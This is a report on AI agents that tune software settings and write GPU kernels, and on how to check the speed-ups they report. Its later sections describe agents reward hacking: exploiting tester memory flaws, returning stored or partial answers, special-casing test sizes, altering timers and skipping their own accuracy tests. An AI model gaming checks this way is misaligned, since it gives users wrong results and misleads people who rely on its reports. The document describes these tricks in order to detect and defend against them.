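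TuxBot's lead over MLOS depends heavily on Memcached and Xapian. MLOS did so badly on those two that its overall average was 32% worse than leaving Linux alone, which inflates TuxBot's lead. Without them, MLOS gained 50.5% and TuxBot 87.2%, so the lead shrinks to about 24%. Memcached and Xapian should still count, because a live service needs to avoid such collapses, but they are better reported separately. TuxBot is moderately faster than MLOS in ordinary cases and far safer in the worst ones.

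The comparison is also somewhat unfair to MLOS. After 30 trials, TuxBot kept its final settings, but MLOS went on experimenting while its final result was being measured. An operator would more likely have stopped MLOS and kept the best configuration it had found. That might have helped on Memcached, though probably not on Xapian once the queue had built up.

Even excluding Memcached and Xapian, performance during tuning with TuxBot was worse than under the defaults in about 17% of the measurement periods, compared with 29% for MLOS. The services were running during the tests, but their users were simulated, and each benchmark ran alone on a dedicated machine. Real traffic also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to the settings, which makes it harder to tell whether changing them helped.

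TuxBot is meant for services with steady demand, and it should start a new session when the workload has changed a lot. It can also reuse earlier sessions. On three unfamiliar workloads, a summary of the three most similar past sessions raised the average gain from 145% to 203%. But when TuxBot used only the single most similar session, it found worse settings than it did with no memory.

### Language models against statistical search

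Language models have the clearest advantage when each trial takes a lot of time or computing power and good documentation exists. STELLAR needed at most five attempts because it began with a description of each setting and a diagnosis of the workload. A statistical tuner has to run trials to learn that splitting tiny files among many servers is a bad idea.

A model's memory is less reliable than that documentation. Egersdoerfer and colleagues asked three leading models of early 2025 about an obscure Lustre setting called statahead_max. All three gave the wrong maximum value, and GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also explained the setting incorrectly. When STELLAR looked it up in the manual, the older GPT-4o got it right. Newer models may know this setting, but there will always be others that few people have written about, and looking them up takes little effort.

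Statistical search can do better when the job is to find the right numbers. On the Wikipedia workload, the simple Bayesian tuner halved the default latency, while TuxBot reduced it by a tenth. It had only 30 trials in which to do so, which weakens the argument that statistical tuners always need hundreds. (It was adjusting eight settings, and thirteen would be harder.)

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, on the settings used to train a small language model. Given the same budget and a fixed set of settings to tune, classical methods consistently beat agents based on language models. Avoiding configurations that ran out of memory mattered more than trying a wide variety. Letting the models also edit the training code narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The comparison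 covered only one task, however, and the models had no tools or documents to consult, so they lacked the help that made STELLAR work.

The best method in that study was a hybrid called Centaur, which used a language model for 30% of the trials and a classical optimiser for the rest. A model with only 0.8 billion parameters was good enough for this role, which suggests that the classical optimiser did the precise numerical work and needed only occasional input from the model.

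It isn't clear which method should go first. In most hybrids, the language model narrows the search and a statistical tuner finishes it. *Better Together, in the Right Order* proposes the reverse, in which a classical learner that needs little compute finds a promising starting point and the language model continues from there.

Liargkovas and colleagues tested the usual order by having TuxBot narrow the ranges for 10 trials before MLOS took over. With 41 settings on three database workloads, this produced the best final result, an average gain of 204% compared with 156% for TuxBot alone. But on Xapian, the hybrid drove p99 latency above 46 seconds because narrowing the ranges had not removed the dangerous combinations. The hybrid is therefore reasonable for a test copy but risky for a live service.

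## Tuning by writing new code

A tuner that changes settings can choose only among the options a program's developers built in. If all of those options are slow, someone has to write new code. The tuning formula is then little help, because Θ lists every permitted choice of settings, and nobody can list every possible program. The gains can be larger, since a new kernel can carry out a computation in a way that no setting offers. But a rewritten program may also give different answers, which a larger cache rarely causes, so every new version needs a fresh test of correctness.

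AMD's *GEAK V3* describes a job that falls between choosing settings and writing new code. GEAK is AMD's agent system for making kernels faster. Vendors supply many ready-made kernels for matrix multiplication, and the fastest one depends on the sizes of the matrices. GEAK records the sizes that a workload uses, times the ready-made kernels on them and sets the serving engine to use the fastest one for each size. AMD says that this preserves correctness "by construction", because GEAK chooses only among kernels that give equivalent results. Kernels that an agent writes itself don't have this guarantee.

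Companies need new kernels because the ready-made ones don't cover everything. According to Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), the number of kernels needed grows with the number of chip types, multiplied by the number of model designs and the number of operations in each. At Meta this comes to thousands of combinations, more than experts have time to tune. An operation that has no kernel for the accelerator has to run on the ordinary processor or by some slow general route.

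### From profile to new kernel

The work starts with a profiler, a tool that records how long each kernel runs. This shows where a faster kernel would help. If a kernel takes a share *p* of the total running time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole program becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times faster, a rule known as Amdahl's law. Making a kernel five times faster speeds up the program by only 1.6% if that kernel takes 2% of the time. A mere 15% improvement to a kernel that takes 60% of the time speeds up the program by 8.5%.

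AMD's *GEAK v4* (2026) describes a redesign of GEAK around this rule. The system ranks kernels by their share of GPU time multiplied by the speed-up that seems achievable. Taken literally, this formula can rank kernels in the wrong order. A kernel that takes half the time and can't be improved scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while one that takes a tenth of the time and could run four times as fast scores only 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Ranking by the time saved, p(1 − 1/s), where p is the kernel's share of the time and s is the speed-up, would put them in the right order. A wrong ranking would waste effort but shouldn't produce a false result, because GEAK measures the whole service again after each change.

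Next, the agent has to find out why the kernel is slow. A common reason is that most of the chip is idle. *VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists "split-K attention", a well-known remedy for idle cores, among the changes its agents made on AMD's MI300A chips.

Attention is the part of a language model that retrieves information from earlier in the conversation. For each new token, the model scores every earlier token, turns the scores into weights and takes a weighted average of the vectors stored for those tokens. It does this separately in several "heads". Suppose a simple kernel gives each head to one core, and a model with 32 heads is answering one user. An MI300A has 228 cores, so 196 are idle while the other 32 work through thousands of tokens each. If the agent rewrites the kernel to divide each head's tokens into seven pieces, the resulting 224 pieces can occupy nearly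 the whole chip.

The seven partial answers then have to be merged, which takes some care. For piece *i*, let *m*ᵢ be its highest score. The core computes *l*ᵢ, the sum of e^(score − mᵢ) over the tokens in the piece, and **o**ᵢ, the sum of the stored vectors multiplied by those same factors. With *m* as the highest score in any piece, the final answer is

**o** = Σ e^(mᵢ − m) **o**ᵢ / Σ e^(mᵢ − m) lᵢ.

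This equals the original weighted average, apart from rounding. The gain depends on the load. With 64 users there are already 2,048 heads to process, enough to keep every core busy, so splitting the heads further only adds the work of merging.

After rewriting the kernel, the agent compiles it, tests it and times it against the old one. The test needs to include conversations too long to fit in one piece. If the agent forgot the factor e^(mᵢ − m), for example, the kernel would still give correct answers for shorter conversations, where the factor is 1. The test also has to allow for small differences in the output, because adding numbers in another order changes the rounding.

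Before GEAK accepts a speed-up reported by the agent that wrote the kernel, a second agent applies the change to a clean copy and measures it against the original. Ordinary code controls the loop, the budget and when to stop, and calls a language model only where the work needs technical judgement.

In one case, AMD used GEAK to speed up MiniMax M3, a model that saves time by scoring blocks of 128 tokens and applying attention only to the most relevant ones. The old scoring kernel used the chip's matrix-multiplication hardware even for a single query, when one of the matrices had only one column. GEAK added a separate route for this case that multiplies and adds the numbers directly. It also changed the attention kernel to process each block in smaller pieces that suit AMD's hardware. Together, the changes raised throughput by 42%, from 1,184 to 1,683 tokens per second, and cut the median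 wait for the first token from 1.9 seconds to 0.9. The model's score on a test of school mathematics stayed about the same.

### GEAK and Hyperloom at AMD

Version 3 of GEAK mainly optimised one kernel at a time. On AMD's test kernels, it made those written in Triton 1.64 times as fast on average and those written in HIP 1.99 times as fast. Version 4 made them 2.21 and 2.72 times as fast. AMD also tested version 4 on the kernels that take the most time in real services, many of which engineers had already tuned. It made these only 1.33 times as fast on average, compared with 1.09 for Claude Code without GEAK. In a related test, running longer raised the average from 1.30 after 47 minutes to 1.51 after 104 minutes.

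Whole services gained more than these averages suggest, with throughput rising by 25% to 108% on five models. The throughput of Qwen3-14B rose by 96% after GEAK replaced its kernel for multiplying 8-bit matrices. By Amdahl's law, the old kernel must have taken at least 49% of the running time. Matrix multiplication is probably the most thoroughly studied operation in the field, so a gain this large suggests that the old kernel was a bad match for the chip. A user who already had a well-matched kernel would gain much less.

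AMD's *Hyperloom* describes the larger system that now includes GEAK. One agent reads the profiler's output and lists the bottlenecks. GEAK then works on individual kernels while another agent system, Arbor, looks for improvements across the whole workload. A separate tool tests candidates for speed and correctness. According to AMD's *What is Hyperloom?*, the run ends with new code and a report on the proposed changes and their expected gains, which an engineer can review before adopting the changes.

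AMD says Hyperloom cuts the work from weeks to hours, but it has not published a timed comparison with engineers. The best figure for Hyperloom's effect on speed is still the 38% from the July demonstration. NAND Research's *AMD Launches Helios Rack-Scale Platform, MI400 Series and Strong Partnerships* notes that every headline benchmark at the event came from AMD's own laboratories. AMD also claims that inference runs 3.3 times as fast on average, but according to StorageReview's *AMD ROCm 10 Arrives with ROCm.AI GA, Hyperloom Agents, AMD Skills*, that figure compares the whole ROCm.AI package with an older version of ROCm, so it doesn't measure Hyperloom's own effect.

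### KernelEvolve at Meta

Meta's agent system, KernelEvolve, writes a kernel by searching a tree in which each node is a version of the kernel. It may try hundreds of versions. It can refine a promising one, compare it with others from the same parent, or start again without any history when progress stalls. When the profiler shows that a kernel spends its time waiting for memory, the system looks up how the chip's memory works and gives that information to the language model.

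This lookup is essential for MTIA, a family of chips that Meta designs for itself. Meta keeps the chips' documentation private, so no public language model has learned to program them. Meta therefore loads the manuals, instruction lists and known tricks into KernelEvolve's knowledge base. Meta reports that the resulting kernels raised training throughput by more than 25% on one advertising model.

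On NVIDIA chips, inference throughput on another advertising model rose by over 60%. This is the more impressive result, since Meta says the model already used highly optimised kernels from a compiler and from vendors' libraries. *KernelEvolve* (2025), the paper on the same system, reports gains of 1.25 to 17 times for production workloads. Meta says KernelEvolve's code is in production, where it helps to answer trillions of requests a day. Anthropic has not said that Claude's kernels for AMD are in production.

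Meta says it checks every kernel for "bitwise accuracy" against a reference. The split attention kernel would fail a literal bitwise check because its rounding differs slightly, so the real check is probably looser for some operations. On KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing problems from Stanford, KernelEvolve produced correct and faster kernels every time. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* reports that another agent system also solved all 250 correctly, so the benchmark no longer separates the best systems by correctness. On the 100 first-level problems, KernelAgent's kernels were on average 1.56 times as fast as those from PyTorch's own compiler.

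### Thirty-five hours on an unfamiliar chip

Alibaba gave its Qwen3.7-Max model a harder starting point. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code*, the model had to speed up an attention kernel for SGLang on the ZW-M890, an accelerator from Alibaba's chip division. Alibaba says the model had never seen the chip's design in training. It received an existing Triton kernel but no manual, sample code or measurements.

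The model worked for about 35 hours, made 1,158 tool calls and tested kernels 432 times, roughly once every five minutes. Its final kernel was on average 10 times as fast as the Triton one. In the same setup, the speedup was 7.3 times for GLM 5.1, 5 for Kimi K2.6, 3.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.1 for Qwen3.6-Plus, Alibaba's previous model.

Some of that spread arose because a session ended when a model went five rounds without making a tool call, and some of the weaker models stopped early this way. A harness that prompted them to continue might have narrowed the gap. The comparison also leaves out the strongest American models. On the hardest level of KernelBench, Alibaba itself reports that Claude Opus 4.6 produced faster kernels on 98% of problems, against 96% for Qwen3.7-Max.

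The tenfold gain is hard to interpret without knowing how good the Triton kernel was. Triton code can run on many kinds of chip, but a kernel may run very inefficiently on a chip it hasn't been adapted to. An engineer who knew the ZW-M890 might have made the kernel five times faster in an afternoon, or might have needed a month to match the agent. Alibaba made the model and the chip and ran the test, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* cautions that no independent benchmark has confirmed the result. An outside check is especially important because Alibaba counted more than 1,600 attempts to cheat by a model it was training on other programming tasks.

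### Kimi K2.6 on a Mac and on an exchange

Moonshot, too, tested its own model, Kimi K2.6. Moonshot reports that in one test the agent wrote a program in Zig, a little-used programming language, to run a small Qwen model on a Mac. Over 12 hours and more than 4,000 tool calls, the agent raised the program's speed from about 15 to about 193 tokens per second.

That is a thirteenfold gain, but only over the agent's own first attempt. LM Studio, a free program that runs language models on personal computers, was only about 20% slower than the final version. A Mac owner could have had most of that speed by installing LM Studio. The agent still did well to beat an established program while writing in a programming language with few examples to learn from.

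In the other test, the agent spent 13 hours on exchange-core, an open-source program that matches buyers with sellers on a financial exchange. It tried 12 strategies and changed more than 4,000 lines. Throughput more than doubled on two measures, from 0.43 to 1.24 million transactions per second on one and from 1.23 to 2.86 million on the other. Gains that large make it hard to believe Moonshot's claim that the program was already near its performance limits.

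Part of this gain may have come from using fewer threads, which is closer to changing a setting than to writing new code. The agent cut the matching threads from four to two and the risk-checking threads from two to one. Fewer threads can be faster when the machine has too few free cores, but on a larger machine the original counts might be faster. Moonshot doesn't say how much each change contributed to the gain or describe how it tested the new program. For an exchange, the testing matters more than the speed, because a wrongly matched order could cost more than a slow one.

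### VibeServe

The agents in these cases improved one kernel or one program. Kamahori and colleagues at the University of Washington had agents write an entire serving engine for a single combination of model, hardware and workload. Engineers have rarely written such engines by hand, because an engine for one customer costs far more than it saves.

The user of VibeServe supplies a slow version of the model that is known to be accurate, a script that compares the new code's outputs with that version's, a speed test and a description of the hardware. A planning agent keeps a list of possible improvements and a file of lessons, and hands out one task at a time. The Implementer agent writes the code. The Accuracy Judge agent starts without the Implementer's conversation, runs the comparison script and checks the code for cheats, such as stored answers to the test prompts. If the code passes,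 a third agent measures its speed and suggests what to try next.

The planner's file of lessons helps it tell a bad idea from a good idea with a bug in it. On one target, the agents failed the accuracy check in all of the first six rounds while they were building a new kind of cache. The working cache became the basis of an engine more than three times as fast as vLLM.

Kamahori and colleagues tested seven kinds of target, one of them on two machines:

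| Target | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, Llama 8B on an H100 | vLLM | Equal throughput |
| Chat, Qwen 397B on four AMD MI300As | SGLang, ported and tuned by VibeServe | 2.33 times the throughput |
| Code editing on an H100 | vLLM | 5.95 times as fast |
| Questions about one long shared text, on an L4 | vLLM | 3.45 times the throughput |
| Live speech recognition on an L4 | vLLM with a plugin | First word 1.69 times as fast |
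| Structured data (JSON) on a MacBook | Apple-specific software, plain decoding | 2.6 times as fast |
| Image generation on a MacBook | The model's research code | 6.27 times as fast |
| Image generation on an H100 | The model's research code | 1.27 times as fast |

VibeServe also beat SGLang's throughput by 5% on the ordinary chat target. The researchers report gains of 1.69 to 6.27 times on the unusual targets, but that range excludes the H100 image case, where the agents cut the delay by 21.4%.

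Matching vLLM is a considerable achievement, but VibeServe includes a library of skills that its developers distilled from the source code of vLLM itself, SGLang and similar engines. With the library, the agents reached about 10,000 tokens per second on the chat target in 25 hours. Without it, they stalled at 1,100 because they kept adjusting details and never attempted larger changes. A single agent doing all the jobs reached 617 tokens per second in 35 hours and repeatedly skipped its own accuracy and speed tests.

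#### Where the unusual gains came from

The code-editing engine uses information that vLLM can't. When a programmer asks for a small correction, most of the new file matches the old one, so the engine treats the old file as a guess at the new one. It checks 16 tokens of the guess in one pass, keeps those that match what the model would have written, and generates a token in the usual way where the guess fails. Checking 16 tokens takes little longer than generating one, because the chip fetches the model's parameters only once. vLLM can do something similar with guesses from a small second model, which makes it about 3 times as fast. VibeServe's engine is 5.95 times as fast as vLLM without these guesses and 2.0 times as fast as vLLM with them.

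For the shared-text target, adding a missing feature to vLLM mattered more than writing a new engine. The requests all began with the same 32,000 tokens, but vLLM could not save this particular model's state at the end of the shared part, so it reprocessed the whole text for each request. When the researchers let the agents start from vLLM's code, the agents added the feature and matched the new engine's speed in about half the time.

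For the MacBook image generator, part of the speed-up depends on what counts as a correct image. The program refines an image in 20 steps. At each step it makes one calculation with the user's description and one without, and uses the difference to steer the image towards the description. The agents changed the program to make the second calculation only once every 16 steps and reuse the result in between, so it makes that calculation twice instead of 20 times. This approximation raised the speed-up from 3.5 to 6.27 times. It passed because the researchers accepted any image close enough to the original by three numerical measures, but under a standard strict enough to rule it out, the speed-up would have been 3.5 times.

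In *Let AI Agents Write Your Serving Stack with VibeServe*, Kamahori, Li and colleagues (2026) also count the failed experiments as a benefit, since a person would otherwise have to run them. On the MacBook, for example, a larger guessing model was slower for JSON because its better guesses didn't make up for the extra time they took.

#### One engine, three ratios

The AMD target shows how much a speedup depends on the baseline. SGLang could not run the 397-billion-parameter model on the MI300A because none of its kernels could handle the model's 4-bit number format on that chip. VibeServe's first working engine produced 12.8 tokens per second, and its last produced 2,242, about 175 times as many. VibeServe's agents also got SGLang running and tuned it to 961 tokens per second, which made the new engine 2.33 times as fast. But the agents had worked on SGLang for much less time. With the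 same 105 hours of work, SGLang reached 1,637 tokens per second, and the new engine was 1.37 times as fast.

The last ratio is the fairest measure of the benefit of starting from scratch. A second comparison, with a smaller Qwen model on older AMD MI250 chips, helps to explain that benefit. At first, each layer of the model ran dozens of small kernels, and each kernel wrote its result to memory for the next one to read. In the new engine, the agents merged these into about ten kernels per layer, which cut the time per step from 27 milliseconds to 11.5 in a test with two requests. The agents working on SGLang mostly merged kernels in pairs, gaining 6 or 7% each time, because SGLang assembles a layer from separate components. After about 25 hours, the new engine produced 1,375 tokens per second, compared with 815 for SGLang.

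For most targets, a new engine cost between $90 and $744 in model use and GPU time, and the AMD engine cost about $3,300. But the owner then has a program that nobody else uses or fixes. The MI250 engine has 14,000 lines of code, and the researchers did not measure how hard their engines are to maintain.

### Where agents gain most

Agents have made the largest gains on targets that experts had not optimised: an Alibaba chip with a generic kernel, a new model on an AMD chip that SGLang didn't support, and an image generator with only research code. VibeServe matched the performance of existing software for Llama on an H100, which engineers had already spent years optimising. GEAK's average speedup of 1.33x on heavily used kernels fits this pattern.

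Weak baselines would produce this pattern even if agents were no better on new targets than on old ones, because slow code is easy to speed up a lot. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* shows how much software for new hardware can improve. On the MI355X, the chip that Claude worked on for Anthropic, SGLang's throughput for one model rose by up to 19 times between February and May 2026, at the same speed for each user. The gain came from updated kernels and a different division of the model among chips. An agent that had made February's version five times as fast would have been well behind the standard software by May.

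Separating the agent's skill from the weakness of the baseline would require giving experts the same targets and the same number of hours, but none of these developers reports such a test. The distinction may not matter much to a company with an unusual model and no kernel engineers, since its realistic alternative is the slow version.

Meta's 60% gain fits the pattern less well, because it came on NVIDIA chips and on top of optimised kernels. This is probably because Meta's advertising models contain many operations that no vendor's library covers, so even on a mature chip some operations can have had little tuning. If so, the amount of work already put into the kernels that take most of the time is a better guide to where an agent will help than the age of the hardware.

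## When a measured speed-up is real

Most of the speed-ups described so far were reported by the people who built the agent. Such a figure is useful to others only if the new version still gives correct output, the baseline is fair, the gain is larger than the measurement noise, and the test resembles real use.

A well-known claim from February 2025 failed the first condition. The Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent system that writes kernels, and reported that it had sped up 186 of 250 tasks, with a median gain of 1.52 times and gains of 50 times or more on a few operations. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, recounts in his newsletter *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found them bogus. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then admitted its system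 had exploited a memory flaw in the program that tested the kernels, which let some of them escape the correctness check.

### Fast because the work is missing

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without doing the intended work. A kernel's score comes from a correctness test and a timer, and an agent can cheat either one. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a kernel can pass the correctness test without computing anything. The evaluation program first runs the reference version, which leaves the right answer in the chip's memory. The agent's kernel then does nothing, and the program reads the leftover answer as the kernel's output and marks it correct.

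Other kernels skip the work where the test cannot detect it. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, but KernelBench tested it only on positive numbers. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a re-test by researchers at Meta and Stanford, reports that GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had exactly the size used in the test. This kernel scored a speed-up of 374 times. The researchers consider the shortcut deliberate, because the code also contained a proper ReLU kernel for every other size. But the prompt had shown the model how the test inputs were made, and the shortcut gives the right answer for those inputs. Either way, a user with negative numbers in data of that size would get wrong results.

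Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, list the tricks that agents used on a benchmark at NVIDIA, along with a defence against each. These are some of them:

| Trick | How it raises the score | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | The program computes the result once, during the correctness check, and returns a copy while the timer runs | New copies of the inputs, at new memory addresses, for every run |
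| Late answer | The program returns a placeholder and computes the result only when the test compares it | Accept only ordinary, finished outputs |
| Hidden work | The work runs in a queue or thread that the timer doesn't cover | Forbid extra queues and count the threads |
| Altered timer | The program replaces the function that reads the clock | Check that the timing functions are unchanged |
| Lower precision | The program calculates with fewer digits and converts the result back | Stricter limits on error |

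In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times by exploiting a harness that reused its inputs. The researchers then added rules against such tricks to every agent's prompt.

An agent may also satisfy a rule literally while defeating its purpose. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes AutoTriton, a model whose developers gave it no reward for code without the marker of a Triton kernel. The model sometimes wrote a kernel with the marker but never called it. Despite the rule, about 10% of its answers to KernelBench's simplest problems involved some kind of hacking.

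#### A test that zeros can pass

KernelBench accepts an output if each number differs from the correct one by no more than a fixed tolerance plus a small allowance that grows with the number's size. For 16-bit numbers, the fixed tolerance is 0.01. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) found that an output of all zeros passes on 4 of the first 60 problems.

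One of the four is a softmax, which turns a row of scores into weights that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 entries, so a typical weight is about 0.0000025, and zero is well within 0.01 of that. One kernel filled in only 0.3% of its output, yet it passed and scored a speed-up of 283 times. The researchers investigated because no chip can move the data that fast. Another kernel treated each piece of 1,024 entries as a separate row, which made its weights about 384 times too large. They were still only about 0.001, so it passed too. Its speed-up of 1.74 times was believable, and for two days the team thought it was their best result.

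The remedy is to compare the error with the size of the answer. For correct output *y* and new output *ŷ*, Agarwal and colleagues require

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ < 0.02,

where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in *y*. An output of zeros has an error of exactly 1, or 100%, whatever the scale. Perfect scores on KernelBench, which several agent systems now report, therefore mean much less if the developers relied on the benchmark's original test.

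#### What Alibaba counted

According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, Qwen3.7-Max monitored a model's training on software-engineering tasks for reward hacking. Over more than 80 hours, Qwen3.7-Max flagged 1,618 cases, including attempts to get the correct answer from GitHub, and added 13 detection rules. The Decoder puts the number of training runs checked at 13,952, so about 12% involved cheating if each flagged case was a separate run.

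The count rose as the monitor gained rules, so it depends partly on which tricks the monitor could detect. Alibaba hasn't published the number of false alarms or an estimate of the cases the rules missed. The count also excludes the 35-hour kernel run, during which the agent had the evaluation script in its workspace. Alibaba doesn't mention checking the result of that run for reward hacking.

### A baseline that someone would use

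A fair baseline is the software someone would otherwise use. By that standard, Kimi K2.6's speed-up on the Mac was 1.2 times, measured against LM Studio, rather than the 13 times measured against its own first version.

A single setting can make even widely used software a slow baseline. Modern NVIDIA GPUs have special units for matrix multiplication, called Tensor Cores. PyTorch doesn't use them for ordinary 32-bit numbers unless the programmer turns on a slightly less precise mode, called TF32, with a line of code. KernelBench left TF32 off in its baseline, so a kernel could look much faster just by turning it on.

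Zhang and colleagues switched it on for the baseline too. They also tested each kernel on the original inputs and on versions that were three times as large, a hundred times smaller, or reversed in sign. GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 times to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch. None of the other six models reached 1 either. On problems that chain several operations together, the fairer baseline caused nearly all of the drop, taking GPT-5.5 from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra inputs lowered it to 0.85. The extra inputs mattered more on single operations such as ReLU, where they alone cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17.

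These results don't settle how well agents perform, because each model wrote five separate answers without being able to test or revise them. Alibaba reports that Qwen3.7-Max, with up to 500 tool calls per problem, reached a median speed-up of 1.98 times on KernelBench's hardest level, but doesn't say whether the baseline used TF32. GPT-5.5 also did better with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default. Its average speed-up on the chained operations was 1.63 times, so it had found real time savings there.

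PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, is another baseline that developers can leave out. Agarwal and colleagues found that it cut the time for one kind of table lookup from 0.182 to 0.044 milliseconds. A new kernel that took 0.091 milliseconds would be twice as fast as plain PyTorch but only about half as fast as the compiled version. Agarwal and colleagues compared every kernel with the fastest baseline they had.

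It helps to choose the baseline before the work starts. *Infer-forge*, an LMSYS blog post about an independently developed agent system for tuning services built on SGLang, recommends fixing the baseline, workload and acceptance tests in a written contract. Changing the GPU type or workload after seeing the numbers counts as a new task, not as an optimisation result.

#### The chip's own limit

The physical limit of the chip is a baseline that no software setting can distort. A computation can't finish sooner than

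T = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth).

The Stanford lab calculates the minimum time for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. The arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and the memory traffic at least 0.029 milliseconds, so a kernel measured at less than 0.138 milliseconds is almost certainly skipping work. The calculation has to count only necessary work, though. For example, GPT-5.6 legitimately sped up one multiplication by not computing the half of the result's entries that are zero.

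The limit also shows how much faster a program could still get. VibeServe's image generator for the MacBook took 15.5 seconds, and Kamahori and colleagues estimate that the same method could not take less than 14.5. A kernel can be much faster than PyTorch without being this close to its limit. Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speed-up over PyTorch and its closeness to the limit, and some kernels that were ten times as fast as PyTorch still took more than ten times the minimum time.

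This check catches only impossible claims. A kernel that skips a third of its work but is otherwise mediocre will still have a plausible run time.

### The best of 432 tries

Two runs of the same program rarely take exactly the same time. The chip changes its clock speed as it warms up or sits idle, and data left in fast memory can make the next run quicker. An agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest therefore tends to pick one that had a lucky measurement.

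Alibaba's agent measured its attention kernel 432 times. Suppose that all 432 versions were equally fast, and that the measurements varied independently around the true speed in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *t* standard deviations, the chance that no reading exceeds that level is

Φ(t)⁴³².

The highest reading has a one-in-two chance of being more than 2.95 standard deviations above the true speed, and on average it is almost exactly 3 above. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2%, the winner would look about 6% faster than it is.

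A false gain of 6% matters little to Alibaba's result, because a tenfold speed-up would still be 9.4-fold without it. But it could account for all of a small gain. After 60 rounds, VibeServe had 5% higher throughput than SGLang on ordinary chat. The best of 60 equally good versions will, by chance, measure about 2.3 standard deviations too fast, or 4.6% with the same 2% noise. Kamahori and colleagues sensibly describe the result as a match.

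Equally good versions are the worst case. If the versions really differ, the winner is more likely to be one of the good ones. When their true speeds also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation τ, the expected false gain from 432 tries is about

3σ² / √(σ² + τ²).

With σ = 2% and τ = 5%, this is 2.2%.

This problem is easy to fix. Once the agent has chosen a winner, someone should discard the old reading and measure the winner again, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over to a new measurement. Runs of the winner and the baseline should alternate on the same machine, so that changes in conditions such as temperature affect both. If each run has 2% noise, ten runs of each leave an error of about 0.9% on the difference (2% × √(2/10)), which is small enough to confirm a gain of 3%. Repeating the whole comparison until it gives a good number would select for luck again.

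Agarwal and colleagues dropped three claimed speed-ups when they timed the kernels again under clean conditions. They also wrongly withdrew a real speed-up because one of their timing programs left the chip idle between runs, which slowed its clock. They list ten measurement errors, two of which had hidden real gains. They found four of the ten by putting a hand-written kernel that they knew to be good through the whole procedure, so this check is worth doing routinely.

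NVIDIA's benchmark reduces noise in its timings by locking the clock speed, clearing the fast memory before each run and averaging three sets of 50 runs after a warm-up. Very short computations need another correction because starting a kernel can take longer than running it. The Stanford lab enlarged its ReLU problem until the standard version took 6.97 milliseconds instead of 0.013.

### From the test to a real service

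A kernel can be correct and measurably faster than a fair baseline, yet make almost no difference to a user. Agarwal and colleagues profiled two language models on NVIDIA A100 chips and found that the models spent 80 to 86% of their time on matrix multiplication and attention kernels from mature libraries. The team assumed agents couldn't improve these kernels. Operations that an agent might improve took 16.8% of the smaller model's time.

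GPT-5.6 had verified speed-ups on 22 of 56 KernelBench problems, with a median of 1.235 times. If it did equally well on the operations in the smaller model, the saving in total time would be about

0.168 × (22/56) × (1 − 1/1.235) = 1.3%.

In a recommender, a model that picks adverts or films for users, operations that could be improved took 58.2% of the running time. On 12 problems that the researchers wrote for this kind of model, GPT-5.6 succeeded on 5, with a median speed-up of 1.552 times. The same calculation gives an 8.6% reduction in total running time. Meta's large gains on advertising models fit this pattern.

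These are projections, and nobody installed the kernels in a service to check them. They seem to conflict with AMD's report that GEAK raised the throughput of whole language-model services by 25 to 108%. This is probably mainly because GEAK did replace matrix-multiplication kernels, on chips whose existing kernels were less well tuned. The estimate of about 1% is reasonable for a popular model on a mature NVIDIA chip but could be far too low elsewhere.

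Numerical precision can matter as much as the choice of model. For one chain of five operations, GPT-5.5 merged the last four into a single kernel. Its version ran at 0.21 times PyTorch's speed with 32-bit numbers and 1.70 times with 16-bit numbers. Zhang and colleagues explain that the multiplication at the start of the chain takes about half as long with 16-bit numbers, so savings on the other steps are a larger share of the total time. This explains a smaller gain at 32 bits, but it hardly explains why the new version would take almost five times as long as PyTorch. The model also got a separate prompt for each precision, so the code may have differed in other ways.

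A speed test can also miss an increase in memory use. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. On a chip whose memory is already nearly full, such a kernel could crash the service or reduce the number of users it can handle at once.

A speed-up has been shown only for the deployment point where it was measured, meaning that combination of model, workload, hardware, software version and service target. Infer-forge accepts a faster kernel as an improvement to a service only when the gain also appears in the complete combination, and that combination passes tests of throughput, latency, correctness and stability.

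### How many speed-ups survive

In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents one set of tests to work with and kept a more realistic set hidden. On KernelBench, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the visible score without improving the hidden one. The rate of such gains rose with longer runs, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

Other studies from 2026 found very different rates:

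| Study | What it checked | What held up |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Agents' optimisations on KernelBench | At most 26.2% also improved on hidden tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.5's best answer to each KernelBench problem | 53% of problems still faster than PyTorch, 0.88 times on average |
| Agarwal and colleagues | GPT-5.6's kernels for 56 problems | 22 speed-ups verified, three claims dropped |
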